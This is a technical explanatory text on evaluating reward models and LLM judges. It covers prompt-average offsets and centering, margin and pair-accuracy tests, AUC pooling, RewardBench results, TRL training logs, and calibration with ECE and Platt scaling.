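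The reference responses might partly explain the losses, since they were two to three times as long as the HelpSteer responses and came from small models. With six references from a third small model, Phi-3.5-mini, the losses shrank to 0.02–0.26 points, and the smallest was indistinguishable from zero. But no reference set improved the selection. The researchers also tried subtracting only part of the reference average, choosing the amount that worked best on half of the prompts and testing it on the rest. In 11 of 12 cases, the best amount was zero.

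Two other pools gave broadly similar results. On IFEval, which contains instructions that a program can check, centering lowered the share of kept responses that followed the instructions by 6–11 percentage points for all six models. For half of the IFEval prompts, all six responses passed or all six failed, so only comparisons with other prompts mattered. On RoSE, a set of news summaries scored by how much of the important content they include, centering clearly hurt four of the six models and hardly changed ArmoRM's result.

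### Training with correct, shuffled or missing averages

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also tested the effect of including information about each prompt's mean rating in training. They trained three versions of the same reward model by regression on ratings, changing only the part of the loss that compares each prompt's mean score with its mean rating. The first version learned from the correct mean ratings. The second learned from mean ratings shuffled among the prompts, to check whether any target would help. The third left out the means, so the loss did not constrain its offsets.

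The models started from Qwen3 language models with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters and were trained on 5,239 HelpSteer prompts, each with four rated responses. The researchers trained every version five times with different random seeds. The table shows the average results on 1,123 new prompts, where picking responses at random would give an average rating of 2.85.

| Size | Mean ratings in training | Average rating of kept responses | Pair accuracy |
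|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | Correct | 3.35 | 75.3% |
| 1.7 billion | Shuffled | 3.23 | 74.7% |
| 1.7 billion | None | 3.23 | 76.1% |
| 0.6 billion | Correct | 3.30 | 73.4% |
| 0.6 billion | Shuffled | 3.18 | 73.7% |
| 0.6 billion | None | 3.20 | 74.2% |

Using the correct means raised the ratings of the selected responses by about 0.1 points at both sizes, with an improvement for every seed. The version without means had the highest pair accuracy, so a developer who compared these models on pair accuracy alone would choose one that selects lower-rated responses.

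The version without means still did much better than random selection. Part of that must come from ranking the responses to each prompt, but a parallel experiment suggests that the prompt averages helped too. The researchers trained the same three versions on 6,667 pairs from HelpSteer2, used them to select from the HelpSteer pool, and then applied reference centering. Selection by the version without means got worse, falling from 3.18 to 3.02, even though nothing in its loss had constrained the prompt averages that centering removed. The version with correct means fell by about as much, from 3.22 to 3.08. The version with shuffled means lost only 0.07, presumably because its averages were less informative.

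This fits the idea that a network learns one scale for all prompts. To tell correct answers from incorrect ones, it has to learn features of correct answers. If it scores those features the same way on every prompt, a prompt with four correct answers will get a higher average score than a prompt with four wrong ones, even though no training pair compared answers to the two prompts.

A Bradley-Terry model trained on the same 6,667 pairs did worse. Its pair accuracy on HelpSteer was close to that of the version with correct means (66.8% against 68.1%), but the responses it kept had an average rating of 3.04, compared with 3.22. Free offsets can explain only about a third of this gap, because the version without means had equally free offsets and reached 3.16. The Bradley-Terry model also learned only which response won, while the others learned from ratings, but adding the difference in ratings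 to its loss raised the average only to 3.07. The researchers also tuned the two kinds of training separately and chose settings that differ in several ways.

### How much of the variation lies between prompts

The evidence so far favours keeping each prompt's average score. The first argument against doing so concerns the size of the differences between these averages. The between-prompt variance share measures this as the fraction of the variance in a set of scores that comes from those differences.

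In the example, the scores 5, 4, −2 and −3 have an overall mean of 1. The averages for prompts A and B are 4.5 and −2.5, each 3.5 from the overall mean, so the variance between prompts is 3.5², or 12.25. Each score is 0.5 from its own prompt's average, so the variance within prompts is 0.5², or 0.25. The share of the total variance that lies between prompts is therefore 12.25 / 12.5, or 98%. If we lower A's scores by 4.5 and raise B's by 2.5, both averages and the share become zero, but the margins within each prompt stay the same, so the pairwise loss doesn't determine the share.

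On HelpSteer2, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found shares of 34–64% for the six reward models. For people's helpfulness ratings of the same responses, the share was −1%, effectively zero. The estimate can fall slightly below zero because it corrects for chance differences between small groups. The models' scores therefore separated the prompts far more than the annotators' ratings did.

This has at least two possible explanations. The reward models may have added large offsets unrelated to quality, or the ratings may hide real differences between prompts. HelpSteer2's annotators rated the responses to a prompt one after another, and they may have judged each response partly against the other. In the training data, the helpfulness ratings of two responses to the same prompt were even slightly negatively correlated (−0.08). But the annotators did not treat every quality this way, since 63% of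 the variance in their complexity ratings was between prompts. The researchers say they can't separate the effects of the rating procedure, the annotators and the responses.

On HelpSteer, where annotators rated each response independently, the human share was 26%. Because each response had only one rating, random disagreement makes this figure too low. The researchers' corrected estimates range from 32% to 55%, depending on how reliable they assume the annotators to be. The shares for eighteen reward models and language-model judges were 45–65%, so the models probably exaggerate the differences between HelpSteer prompts, but by an uncertain amount.

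It can also be appropriate for a large share of the variance in scores to lie between prompts. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) reports that, for a sample of Chatbot Arena prompts, 81% of the variance in the reference labels lay between prompts, as did 74% of the variance in a language-model judge's scores.

The share also depends on the random seed used in training. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained their 1.7-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry model five times, changing only the seed, and its share on HelpSteer2 ranged from 46% to 64%. Across five runs of regression on ratings, the share stayed between 29% and 35%. When training sets no target for the prompts' mean scores, the spread of those means can evidently differ quite a bit between runs on the same data.

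Some of the variation between prompts comes from what the responses have in common, such as their topic. When the researchers replaced every prompt with the same short instruction, the between-prompt share was still 44–59% across the six models on HelpSteer2. The variation that matches people's ratings seems to depend on the prompt itself. On HelpSteer, the models' average scores for the original prompts correlated with people's average ratings at 0.40–0.58. With the fixed instruction, these correlations fell to between −0.03 and 0.15.

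### When the data change

Reward models also differ in how they treat particular kinds of prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski split the single-turn prompts of HelpSteer2 into a longer half and a shorter half. All seventeen models they tested gave lower average scores to responses to the longer prompts, by 0.02–0.39 standard deviations. People's helpfulness ratings differed by only 0.05, not distinguishable from zero, and ten models showed a clearly larger difference than people did. A fixed threshold on the scores of one of those ten would reject responses to long prompts more often, even if people found them just as helpful.

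The thresholds in the previous section, set to keep 30% of one half of HelpSteer, kept 46–60% of HelpSteer2 for five of the six models and 32–33% for the sixth, Skywork-Llama-3.1. The responses kept from HelpSteer2 had average ratings of 3.19–3.39, about the same as those kept from HelpSteer, so the extra responses may well have been good. But different annotators rated the two datasets under different procedures, so a 3.3 in one may not mean the same as a 3.3 in the other. The fraction of kept responses with a rating below 2 was also higher for HelpSteer2, by up to 7.5 percentage points.

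The usefulness of a model's average score for a prompt also varies between datasets. For each HelpSteer prompt, the researchers compared a model's average score on two of the responses with people's average rating of the other two, so that the model got no credit for recognising an individual good response. The correlations were 0.22–0.31, not far below the 0.38 correlation between the human ratings of the two halves. On a set of Reddit posts, with votes on the replies in place of ratings, the models' correlations were only 0.00–0.09, while the votes on the two halves correlated at 0.54. The models' averages therefore contained almost no information about which posts had highly voted replies, though votes are an imperfect measure of quality because they depend on how many people saw the post.

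For some models, centering also lowers the average rating of the kept responses less on HelpSteer2 than on HelpSteer. Subtracting the score of one other response to the same prompt lowered that average by 0.19–0.30 points on HelpSteer. On HelpSteer2, the average fell by only 0.01 and 0.03 points for the two Skywork models, but by 0.24 for URM. With centering, the filter also kept fewer responses that were rated below the other response to their prompt. For Skywork-Llama-3.1, their share of the kept responses fell from 23% to 10%.

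The same problem affects rankings of language models that have answered different prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski randomly assigned each of five language models to one of four sets of prompts, divided by length or topic. They repeated this twenty times and compared each ranking by average score with the ranking from the full set of prompts. Four of the twelve reward models gave the same ranking every time, but the least stable one changed it in 12 of the 20 assignments. Centering did not clearly improve how well the rankings agreed with a language-model judge.

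In *WildReward*, an independent group (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reported results less favourable to pairwise training. They collected 948 responses from real conversations and labelled each one positive or negative according to how the user reacted. They measured how often a positive response outscored a negative one from any conversation, which requires comparing scores across prompts. Their own model, trained to predict four grades of user satisfaction for single responses, separated good responses from bad clearly better than reward models trained on pairs.

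But this test favours their model, because the same automatic procedure labelled both its training data and the test. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested the model on the HelpSteer pool, the responses it kept had an average rating of 3.24, within the range of the six main reward models. It also lost 0.17 points after centering. The advantage Peng and colleagues report may therefore come largely from the match between their training data and their test, although the two experiments use different measures.

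It is also unclear how much a language model gains from training on better-selected data. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski filtered the same training pool with raw scores and with centered scores, got substantially different datasets, and trained a language model on each. Judges preferred neither model. The experiment was probably too weak to detect a difference, since each trained model won only 50–51% of comparisons with the untrained one, and the judges often changed their verdicts when the two answers switched order.

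The evidence that each prompt's average score is useful is still narrow. It comes mostly from two preprints, and the main centering result rests on 378 prompts with one rating per response. A developer who wants to compare raw scores across prompts should first have people rate a sample of the data, using one standard for all the prompts. If the raw scores select higher-rated responses than the centered scores do, the averages are worth keeping for that dataset. The developer should repeat the check when the prompts, the source of the responses or the reward model changes, because the pairwise loss does not ensure that the averages stay useful.

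## Using margins to test whether a model separates good from bad outputs

A margin is the difference between a model's scores for two responses to the same prompt, so the prompt offset cancels and the meaning of a zero score doesn't matter. This makes margins the natural way to test whether a reward model or discriminator can tell good outputs from bad ones. The developer collects prompts that each have one good and one bad output, scores both with the model, and subtracts the bad output's score from the good output's score.

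### Running the test

The prompts have to be held out, meaning that the developer didn't use them to train the model or choose settings. A large network can memorise its training pairs, so wide margins on those pairs are weak evidence that it will separate new ones.

The result also depends on how the developer knows which output is good. For arithmetic or code, a program can often check the answer. Human preferences are less reliable, and wrong labels lower the measured accuracy of a good model. If 80% of the labels are right, a perfect model will agree with only 80% of them. A model that ranks 90% of the pairs correctly will agree with about 74% of the labels if its mistakes are unrelated to the annotators' (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2), so 74% on such a test may be a very good result.

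Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, ran the test on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which people chose between two replies in a conversation. They scored each conversation separately with each of its two final replies, then subtracted one score from the other to get the margin. They examined the distribution of the margins as well as the pair accuracy.

The distribution of margins can reveal problems that a summary number doesn't. Suppose 80 of 100 test pairs are ordinary chat, with margins around 2, and the other 20 are coding questions, with margins around −1. The mean margin is 1.4 and the pair accuracy is 80%, but neither number shows that the model consistently scores the worse code higher. A histogram of the margins has two peaks, and sorting the pairs by topic shows that the negative one comes from the coding questions.

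The test also needs enough pairs. With 100 pairs and a measured accuracy of 80%, the true accuracy could easily be from 72% to 88%. With 1,000 pairs, the range narrows to about 77.5–82.5%. If several pairs share a prompt, they aren't independent, and these ranges are too narrow. In the study of an AI judge described below, Landesberg accounted for this by resampling whole prompts, not single responses, when estimating uncertainty.

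### Reading the training logs

Many developers first see margins in a training log. The reward model trainer in TRL, an open-source library from Hugging Face, records the values below during both training and evaluation. Accuracy in the *TRL documentation* means the same as pair accuracy here.

| Logged value | How the software computes it | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Average pairwise loss | Whether the margins fit the labels better; it is 0.69 when every margin is zero |
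| Accuracy | Share of pairs in which the chosen response scores higher | Whether the model ranks pairs as labelled |
| Margin | Average of chosen score minus rejected score | Average separation, in the model's own unit |
| Mean reward | Average score of chosen and rejected responses together | Whether the general level of the scores is drifting |
| Minimum and maximum reward | Lowest and highest scores, averaged over the logging interval | Whether scores are becoming extreme |

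A rising mean reward does not indicate progress in reward model training, although it is usually the goal in reinforcement learning. The mean covers both good and bad responses, and the pairwise loss sets no target for it. An older edition of Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes an optional extra loss that pulls the scores towards zero, but it is off by default.

The minimum and maximum scores in a batch also depend on which prompts it contains, so they don't show how a typical bad or good response scores. In the earlier example, the two responses to prompt A scored 5 and 4, and the two responses to prompt B scored −2 and −3. If these four responses made up a batch, the logged accuracy would be 100%, the margin 1, the mean reward 1, the minimum −3 and the maximum 5. The gap of 8 between the minimum and maximum comes almost entirely from the difference between the prompts. If each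 prompt's scores were 0.5 and −0.5 instead, the gap would be 1, with the same accuracy and margin. Larger batches also tend to have lower minimums and higher maximums because they contain more responses.

Single lines of the log are noisy. If the software writes a line every 10 steps and each batch has 8 pairs, a line covers only 80 pairs. At a true accuracy of 70%, chance alone can move the logged accuracy by about 10 percentage points in either direction. A developer should look at the trend over many lines or the results on a fixed evaluation set.

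Training accuracy is most reliable during the first pass through the data, when the model scores each pair before learning from it, so the result is close to a test on new pairs. In later passes, accuracy and margin can rise because the model remembers the labels. If they rise on training pairs but not on held-out pairs, the model has stopped learning anything useful about quality.

### Why the mean margin needs pair accuracy beside it

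The mean margin can look good even when a model ranks most pairs in the wrong order. The table shows two possible results on four test pairs.

| Margins | Mean margin | Median margin | Pair accuracy | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 | 2.1 | −0.5 | 25% | 0.73 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 100% | 0.47 |

Judging by the mean alone would favor the model that gets three out of four pairs wrong, because a single large margin raises its mean. The median and the pair accuracy both show the problem. So does the loss, which is higher than the 0.69 a model would get by giving every response the same score. The loss on a pair can't fall below zero, however large the margin, so one very large positive margin can offset only a limited number of mistakes.

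The mean margin also depends on the scale of the scores, so one can't use it to compare reward models that have different scales. One solution is to divide by the standard deviation of the margins, which gives the standardised margin:

d = mean margin / standard deviation of the margins.

Doubling the scores doubles both numbers and leaves d unchanged. If the margins follow a bell curve (a normal distribution), d also determines the pair accuracy:

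pair accuracy = Φ(d),

where Φ(d) is the fraction of a standard bell curve that lies below d. A d of 0 corresponds to 50%, 0.5 to 69%, 1 to 84%, and 2 to 98%. For example, a reward model with a mean margin of 3 and a standard deviation of 6 has a d of 0.5. Another with a mean margin of only 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25 has a d of 2. It separates good from bad far more reliably, though its mean margin is one sixth as large.

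The formula fails when the margins are far from normally distributed. The margins 10, −0.5, −0.5 and −0.5 have a standard deviation of 4.5 and a d of 0.47, which would suggest an accuracy of 68%, but the actual accuracy is 25%. Both d and the actual accuracy are therefore worth computing. If the actual accuracy differs from the one d suggests, a few extreme margins or a mixture of different kinds of prompts may be responsible, and the histogram will usually show which.

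A mean margin can also be statistically significant when the model separates good from bad outputs poorly. If d is 0.1 on 2,000 pairs, the mean margin is about 4.5 standard errors above zero, so it is almost certainly not due to chance. But if the margins are normally distributed, the model ranks only 54% of pairs correctly. The number of pairs affects how sure we can be that the model separates good from bad at all, while d measures how well it does so.

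### Accuracy within prompts and across prompts

Test results sometimes come as an AUC (area under the ROC curve) instead of a pair accuracy. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen good output scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one, with ties counted as half. If the outputs come from many prompts, AUC is a pooled comparison, so prompt offsets affect it.

In the earlier example with prompts A and B, the pair accuracy is 100%. For the pooled AUC, we compare each good response with each bad one, including the one from the other prompt. The good response to A (5) scores higher than both bad responses. The good response to B (−2) scores higher than the bad response to B (−3) but lower than the bad response to A (4). The good response scores higher in three of the four comparisons, so the AUC is 0.75.

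With more prompts, the AUC falls further. Suppose there are n prompts, each with one good and one bad response, and the model ranks every pair correctly, but its offsets are much larger than its margins. There are n² ways to compare a good response with a bad one. The n comparisons within prompts are all correct. In the other n(n − 1) comparisons, the prompt with the larger offset always wins, whether its response is good or bad, so exactly half are correct. This gives

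AUC = (n + n(n − 1)/2) / n² = (n + 1) / (2n),

which is 0.75 for 2 prompts, 0.55 for 10 and 0.505 for 100. A model that never makes a mistake within a prompt can thus look as if it were guessing. Subtracting each prompt's mean score first would, in this example, raise the AUC to 1.

Pair accuracy suits best-of-n sampling, while the pooled AUC suits filtering with a fixed threshold. Peng and colleagues used a pooled measure of this kind for *WildReward*. Oprea and Bâra report AUCs below 0.74 for ten models that used only the text, and up to 0.84 after they added features such as response length and a toxicity score. If such AUCs are computed from scores pooled across conversations, part of the shortfall may come from offsets between conversations rather than errors in ranking replies.

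Pooling can also make a model look better than it is. Suppose an easy prompt has three good responses and one bad one, and a hard prompt has one good response and three bad ones. A model scores every response to the easy prompt 1 and every response to the hard prompt 0. It can't rank responses to the same prompt. But a random good response beats a random bad one 56% of the time, ties with it 38% of the time, and loses 6% of the time, so the AUC is again 0.75. This can't happen when every prompt has one good and one bad response, which is a reason to build the test that way.

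### Choosing the best of four responses

Landesberg found a pattern much like this in an LLM judge, a language model prompted to grade responses. The judge, GPT-5, scored responses to 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena on a scale of 0 to 100. The main test used four responses to each prompt, all from large Llama models. The dataset included a reference score for each response, which Landesberg treated as its true quality, though he notes that these scores are only proxies.

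Across all the responses, the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores. After each prompt's average was subtracted from both sets of scores, the correlation was 0.27. Much of the overall agreement was about which prompts had better responses on average, which doesn't help choose between responses to the same prompt. The 0.47 could therefore make the judge look more useful for best-of-n sampling than it is.

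To measure the practical effect, Landesberg had the judge pick one of the four responses to each prompt and calculated

recovery = (quality of the judge's picks − quality of random picks) / (quality of the best picks − quality of random picks),

where each quality is an average over prompts. Recovery is 0% for a judge no better than chance and 100% for one that always finds the best response. GPT-5 reached 21.0%. It picked the best response 31.6% of the time, when guessing would give 25%.

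Tied scores were a large part of the problem. The judge used only about 20 different values and gave identical scores to 66.5% of the pairs of responses to the same prompt. Landesberg gives an example in which four responses have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge gives all four the same score, the selection is random and the expected quality is about 0.74. When the judge scored two responses differently, its ranking matched that of the reference scores 67.6% of the time.

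In one experiment on 7,000 matched pairs, asking the judge to compare two responses directly cut ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. Both recovery figures were higher because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately bad response. But in a stricter test with four candidates and a fixed computing budget, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each response. Reward models usually have far fewer ties because their scores can take many more values, so the reduction in ties may not carry over to them.

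Landesberg repeated the test with five judges on a shared sample of 500 prompts.

| Judge | Correlation across all responses | Correlation within prompts | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Overall correlation was higher than within-prompt correlation for all five judges. Ranking the judges by overall correlation gives the same order as ranking them by recovery, whereas ranking them by within-prompt correlation swaps Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1-mini. Overall correlation would therefore have been a good way to choose among these judges, but it is a poor guide to how much a given judge will improve the responses, which is Landesberg's main point.

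The gap between overall correlation and recovery may be wider when all the candidates come from one model, as they usually do in best-of-n sampling. In a pilot of this kind with 24 prompts, the overall correlation was 0.70, but recovery was only 2.2%. With so few prompts, the exact figures aren't reliable.

### Comparing margins with the noise floor

A reward model rarely gives two equally good answers to the same prompt the same score, so even within a prompt, a difference in score does not always reflect a difference in quality. The typical gap between equally good answers is a noise floor, and a margin between a good and a bad answer is convincing only if it is clearly larger than that gap.

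Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, built this comparison into a benchmark for reward models. One of its six parts, called Ties, has 102 questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". The researchers wrote the questions by hand with some help from AI models. A reward model's result on Ties is a weighted score with two components:

- accuracy, which requires every correct answer to score higher than every incorrect one;
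- whether the margin between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring correct answers.

Here is an invented example of how a model can meet the accuracy requirement without meeting the other one.

| Answer | Correct? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Yes | 3.0 |
| Green | Yes | 2.2 |
| Violet | Yes | 1.6 |
| Brown | No | 1.2 |
| Black | No | −2.0 |

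Every correct answer outscores every incorrect one, and the correct answers average 2.7 points higher. But violet, a correct answer, scores only 0.4 above brown, an incorrect one, while red, also correct, scores 1.4 above violet. The model therefore separates these two correct answers more strongly than it separates violet from brown. Which gap is larger doesn't depend on the offset or scale of the scores.

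A model's result on Ties can differ a lot from its results on other tests. Malik and colleagues trained many reward models with the Bradley-Terry loss. One, built on an 8-billion-parameter Tulu model, scored 93.7% on a test of recognising off-topic answers but only 57.5 on Ties. Another, built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and trained on more preference data, scored 81.4% on the off-topic test and 87.6 on Ties. A developer who ran only the off-topic test would not notice that the Tulu-based model has much more trouble with equally correct answers.

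One can measure the noise floor in any margin test by adding a second good output for each prompt. The order of two equally good outputs is arbitrary, so the useful number is the absolute gap between their scores. If 95% of these gaps are smaller than 1.2, a margin of 0.4 on one prompt is weak evidence that the model separates the good output from the bad one. Small margins over many prompts can be stronger evidence. If the margins average 0.4 and vary as much as the signed gaps between good outputs, and both are normally distributed, the pair accuracy is about 74%, which chance could not explain over 1,000 prompts.

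Outputs that are equally good are hard to find for this check. Two answers can both be correct and still differ in clarity or tone, and a reward model that prefers the clearer one isn't making a mistake. Short factual answers avoid most of this problem, but they are unlike the long responses that reward models usually score. Malik and colleagues found that Ties results predicted performance in best-of-n sampling less well than results on most other parts of their benchmark. They attribute this to their best-of-n tasks, which didn't require the skill that Ties tests.

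### How the choice of bad examples decides the result

A margin test compares good outputs with the bad outputs someone chose to include. If the bad outputs are obviously bad, nearly any model will pass. Landesberg's dataset shows how strong this effect can be. It also contains a deliberately unhelpful response to each prompt, which he left out of the main test. Including these responses changed the judge's results as follows.

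| | Four similar responses | With the unhelpful response added |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation across all responses | 0.47 | 0.82 |
| Agreement on which of two responses is better, excluding ties | 67.6% | 88.2% |
| Recovery | 21.0% | 67.2% |

The judge and its scores for the original four responses had not changed. On untied pairs that included the unhelpful response, the judge agreed with the reference scores 98.2% of the time. These easy pairs raised the average, but the judge was no better at the comparisons it would make in practice.

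*RewardBench* (2024), an early benchmark for reward models, has an easier and a harder set of chat pairs. Many of the easier pairs contain one response from a strong model and one from a weak model. The harder set includes pairs in which the bad response is well written but answers a different question. A reward model built on Mistral-7B ranked 97.8% of the easier pairs correctly but only 50.7% of the harder ones, about the same as guessing.

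The good and bad responses also differ in length. In one of the easier groups, the good responses averaged 2,283 characters and the bad ones 646, so a model could do well by preferring long responses. In one of the harder groups, the good responses averaged 735 characters and the bad ones 1,623, so the same preference would lead to mistakes. A developer can check for such shortcuts by ranking the responses in each test pair by length alone. If this does nearly as well as the reward model, the test measures little besides length.

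Researchers then built tests with subtler differences. *RM-Bench* (2024) checks whether reward models can detect small errors and whether the style of a response biases their scores. Of the nearly 40 reward models it tested, even the best had difficulty beating random guessing when style favored the wrong answer. Newer models have done better on the same benchmark.

*RewardBench 2* shows how much results vary with the type of error. Outside the Ties category, each question has one good response and three bad ones, and the reward model has to give the good one the highest score. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. These are the results for QRM-Gemma-2-27B, one of the strongest reward models when the benchmark came out.

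| Part of the benchmark | What is wrong with the bad responses | Good response ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | They comply with a request that they should refuse | 95.8% |
| Focus | They are off topic or don't answer the question | 95.4% |
| Factuality | They contain factual errors | 78.5% |
| Math | The answer is wrong | 69.9% |
| Precise instruction following | They break a specific rule, such as avoiding the letter "u" | 37.2% |

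For the part on precise instructions, Malik and colleagues took all four responses to a prompt from the same language model, so that the responses would be similar in quality apart from the broken rule. Differences in writing quality are then of little help to a reward model, which is probably part of the reason for the low score. The benchmark was still hard for the 188 models in a later list of results, Stanford AIMS Lab's *RewardBench 2* entry, which marks it as not saturated.

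Deliberately inserted errors can be easier to spot than natural ones. For the factuality questions, Malik and colleagues got some of the bad responses by telling a language model to include subtle mistakes, and others by collecting normal responses that turned out to be wrong. The questions were hardest for reward models when all the bad responses contained natural mistakes. The reward models' scores on the different versions were highly correlated, so the kind of mistake had little effect on their ranking, but it did affect how good each one appeared to be. A developer who plants errors to build a margin test should therefore expect the result to be somewhat too high.

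Another option is to collect many ordinary responses and check which ones are wrong. LMArena, the organisation behind Chatbot Arena, did this for part of its benchmark in *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, sampling 32 responses to each of 2,555 prompts with verifiable answers. The good and bad responses to a prompt can then come from the same model, and the bad ones contain the kinds of mistakes found in responses the reward model will have to score in use.

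Using the same source for good and bad responses matters because a reward model's scores can depend on more than quality. Malik and colleagues had reward models score responses from eight language models to 977 prompts. The reward models showed a slight but statistically significant preference for responses from the language model they were built on, or from its close relatives. If all the good responses in a test come from one language model and all the bad ones from another, part of the margin may reflect this preference.

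The number of bad responses also affects accuracy. Scores on *RewardBench 2* are about 20 percentage points lower than on the first *RewardBench*, partly because the questions are harder and partly because the model must rank each good response above three bad ones instead of one. Suppose the scores of good and bad responses follow bell curves of equal width. A reward model that ranks 90% of pairs correctly will put the good response above three bad ones only about 78% of the time, and a model that ranks 80% of pairs correctly will do so about 61% of the time. A model can therefore score lower on a test with four responses while separating good from bad equally well.

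A high score on such a test predicts success in some uses better than in others. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 responses on a range of tasks, and the results correlated with the models' benchmark scores at 0.87. For reinforcement learning, the benchmark scores were mostly useful for identifying very poor reward models. They used 17 reward models to train the same Tulu language model, which averaged 54.1 on their tasks before this training. Nine reward models from the same family as the language model, trained on similar prompts, had benchmark scores from about 50 to 69, and all of them raised the average to roughly 60. Three reward models built on Llama 3.1 Instruct had higher benchmark scores, from 69 to 73, but raised the average only to between 54.5 and 56.4.

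## What the size of a margin means

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the sigmoid of a margin is the predicted chance that a person prefers the good response. This chance is 0.73 for a margin of 1, 0.88 for a margin of 2 and 0.98 for a margin of 4. Pair accuracy depends only on the sign of the margin, so a model can rank pairs well and still get these chances badly wrong.

If margins gave accurate probabilities, a developer cleaning a preference dataset could send pairs with margins near zero to more annotators. The developer could also treat a label that contradicted a margin of 4 as a probable mistake, since only about 2 people in 100 should disagree with the model's ranking.

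Even an accurate predicted probability measures what share of people would prefer a response, not how much better that response is. If two answers are identical except that one contains a typo, nearly everyone will choose the clean one, so the margin should be large, although the typo hardly matters. Two very different poems might divide readers evenly, and then the margin should be near zero, even if every reader has a strong preference.

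### Checking the predicted chances

The test requires held-out pairs that people have judged. For each pair, the developer takes the response with the higher score and computes the predicted chance that people prefer it, which is the sigmoid of the absolute difference between the two scores. Starting from the response labelled good would be a mistake, because people preferred it in every pair by definition.

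The developer then sorts the pairs into bins by predicted chance. In each bin, the average prediction should match the share of pairs in which people preferred the higher-scoring response. Here is an invented result for 1,000 pairs.

| Predicted chance | Pairs | Average prediction | Pairs where people agreed with the ranking | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 200 | 0.55 | 105 (0.525) | 0.025 |
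| 0.6–0.7 | 200 | 0.65 | 115 (0.575) | 0.075 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 200 | 0.75 | 127 (0.635) | 0.115 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 200 | 0.85 | 141 (0.705) | 0.145 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 200 | 0.96 | 166 (0.83) | 0.13 |

In the 0.8–0.9 bin, the scores differ by about 1.7 points, and the average prediction is 0.85. If the predictions were accurate, people would agree with the model's ranking in about 170 of the 200 pairs. They agreed in 141, so the average prediction is 14.5 percentage points too high.

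The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of pairs in each bin:

ECE = Σ (pairs in bin / all pairs) × |observed share − average prediction|.

The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.098 here, which means that the predictions are off by about 10 percentage points on average. Even a perfectly calibrated model would get an ECE of about 0.02 on a test of this size. With 200 pairs in a bin, chance can easily move the observed share by 5 points, and the gaps can't cancel because the formula uses absolute values. The ECE also depends on how many bins the developer uses and where they begin and end.

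A reward model can have a low ECE and still be unable to rank responses. If it gave every response the same score, its predicted probability of preference would be 0.5 for every pair. With ties broken by coin flips, people would agree with the ranking about half the time, so the ECE would be close to zero.

In the invented example, all the margins are about twice as large as they should be. Halving a difference of 1.7 gives a predicted chance of 0.70, which is what the annotators' choices show. Platt scaling is a standard way to find such a correction. It fits two numbers, a slope a and an intercept b, so that

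sigmoid(a × score difference + b)

predicts the held-out judgements as well as possible. The slope in the example would be about 0.5. A slope below 1 means that the margins are too large, and a slope above 1 means that they are too small.

For this fit, the score difference is the score of the response shown first minus the score of the one shown second, regardless of which is better. The intercept should then be near zero. If it is clearly positive, people chose the first response more often than the scores can explain, perhaps because of its position.

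Platt scaling with a positive slope and no intercept doesn't change the order of any pair, so pair accuracy in the example stays at 65.4%. The corrected probabilities still need to be checked on pairs that weren't used in the fit. Peng and colleagues applied Platt scaling to their WildReward model, which then had a calibration error of 2.76%.

### What calibration tests have found

Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022) includes an early test of how well reward models' predicted probabilities match people's choices. Models trained only on helpfulness comparisons were well calibrated. Models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons were slightly underconfident, meaning that people agreed with their rankings somewhat more often than predicted. So margins from ordinary Bradley-Terry training can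 correspond roughly to the probabilities the formula gives, at least on data like the training data.

Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, tested the Bradley-Terry reward models on the leaderboard of RewardBench 2. Most questions in that benchmark have one good response and three bad ones, so the researchers used the extension of the Bradley-Terry formula to four responses:

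P(response i is the best) = e^ri / (e^r1 + e^r2 + e^r3 + e^r4).

If the four responses score 2, 1, 0 and 0, the top one gets a predicted chance of 61%. (The formula in the paper's appendix leaves out the exponentials, probably a misprint, since dividing raw scores, which may be negative, would not give probabilities.) The researchers pooled the predictions for all four responses to every question, sorted them into ten bins and computed the ECE.

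Better-calibrated models tended to rank higher on the benchmark. The link was strongest for questions on safety and staying on topic, and weakest for mathematics and precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that quality varies more gradually in the first two areas, whereas a small slip in mathematics can make the whole answer wrong, so confidence is a poorer guide to correctness there.

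Part of the link is probably arithmetic, because a model that is nearly always right and gives wide margins will have a low ECE on a benchmark with reliable labels. The labels also mark which response is correct, not which one people would choose. If people sometimes prefer a well-written wrong answer, a reward model that predicted their choices perfectly would look miscalibrated on this test. A developer who wants to use margins to predict people's choices still needs to test them against those choices, even after picking a model with high benchmark accuracy.

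Good calibration over a whole test set can also hide errors that cancel. Suppose a model gives a margin of 2 to each of 100 pairs of arithmetic answers and 100 pairs of poems. People agree with its ranking on 98 of the arithmetic pairs and 78 of the poem pairs. The overall agreement is 176 of 200, or 88%, which matches the rate predicted by a margin of 2, but the margins are too small for arithmetic and too large for poems.

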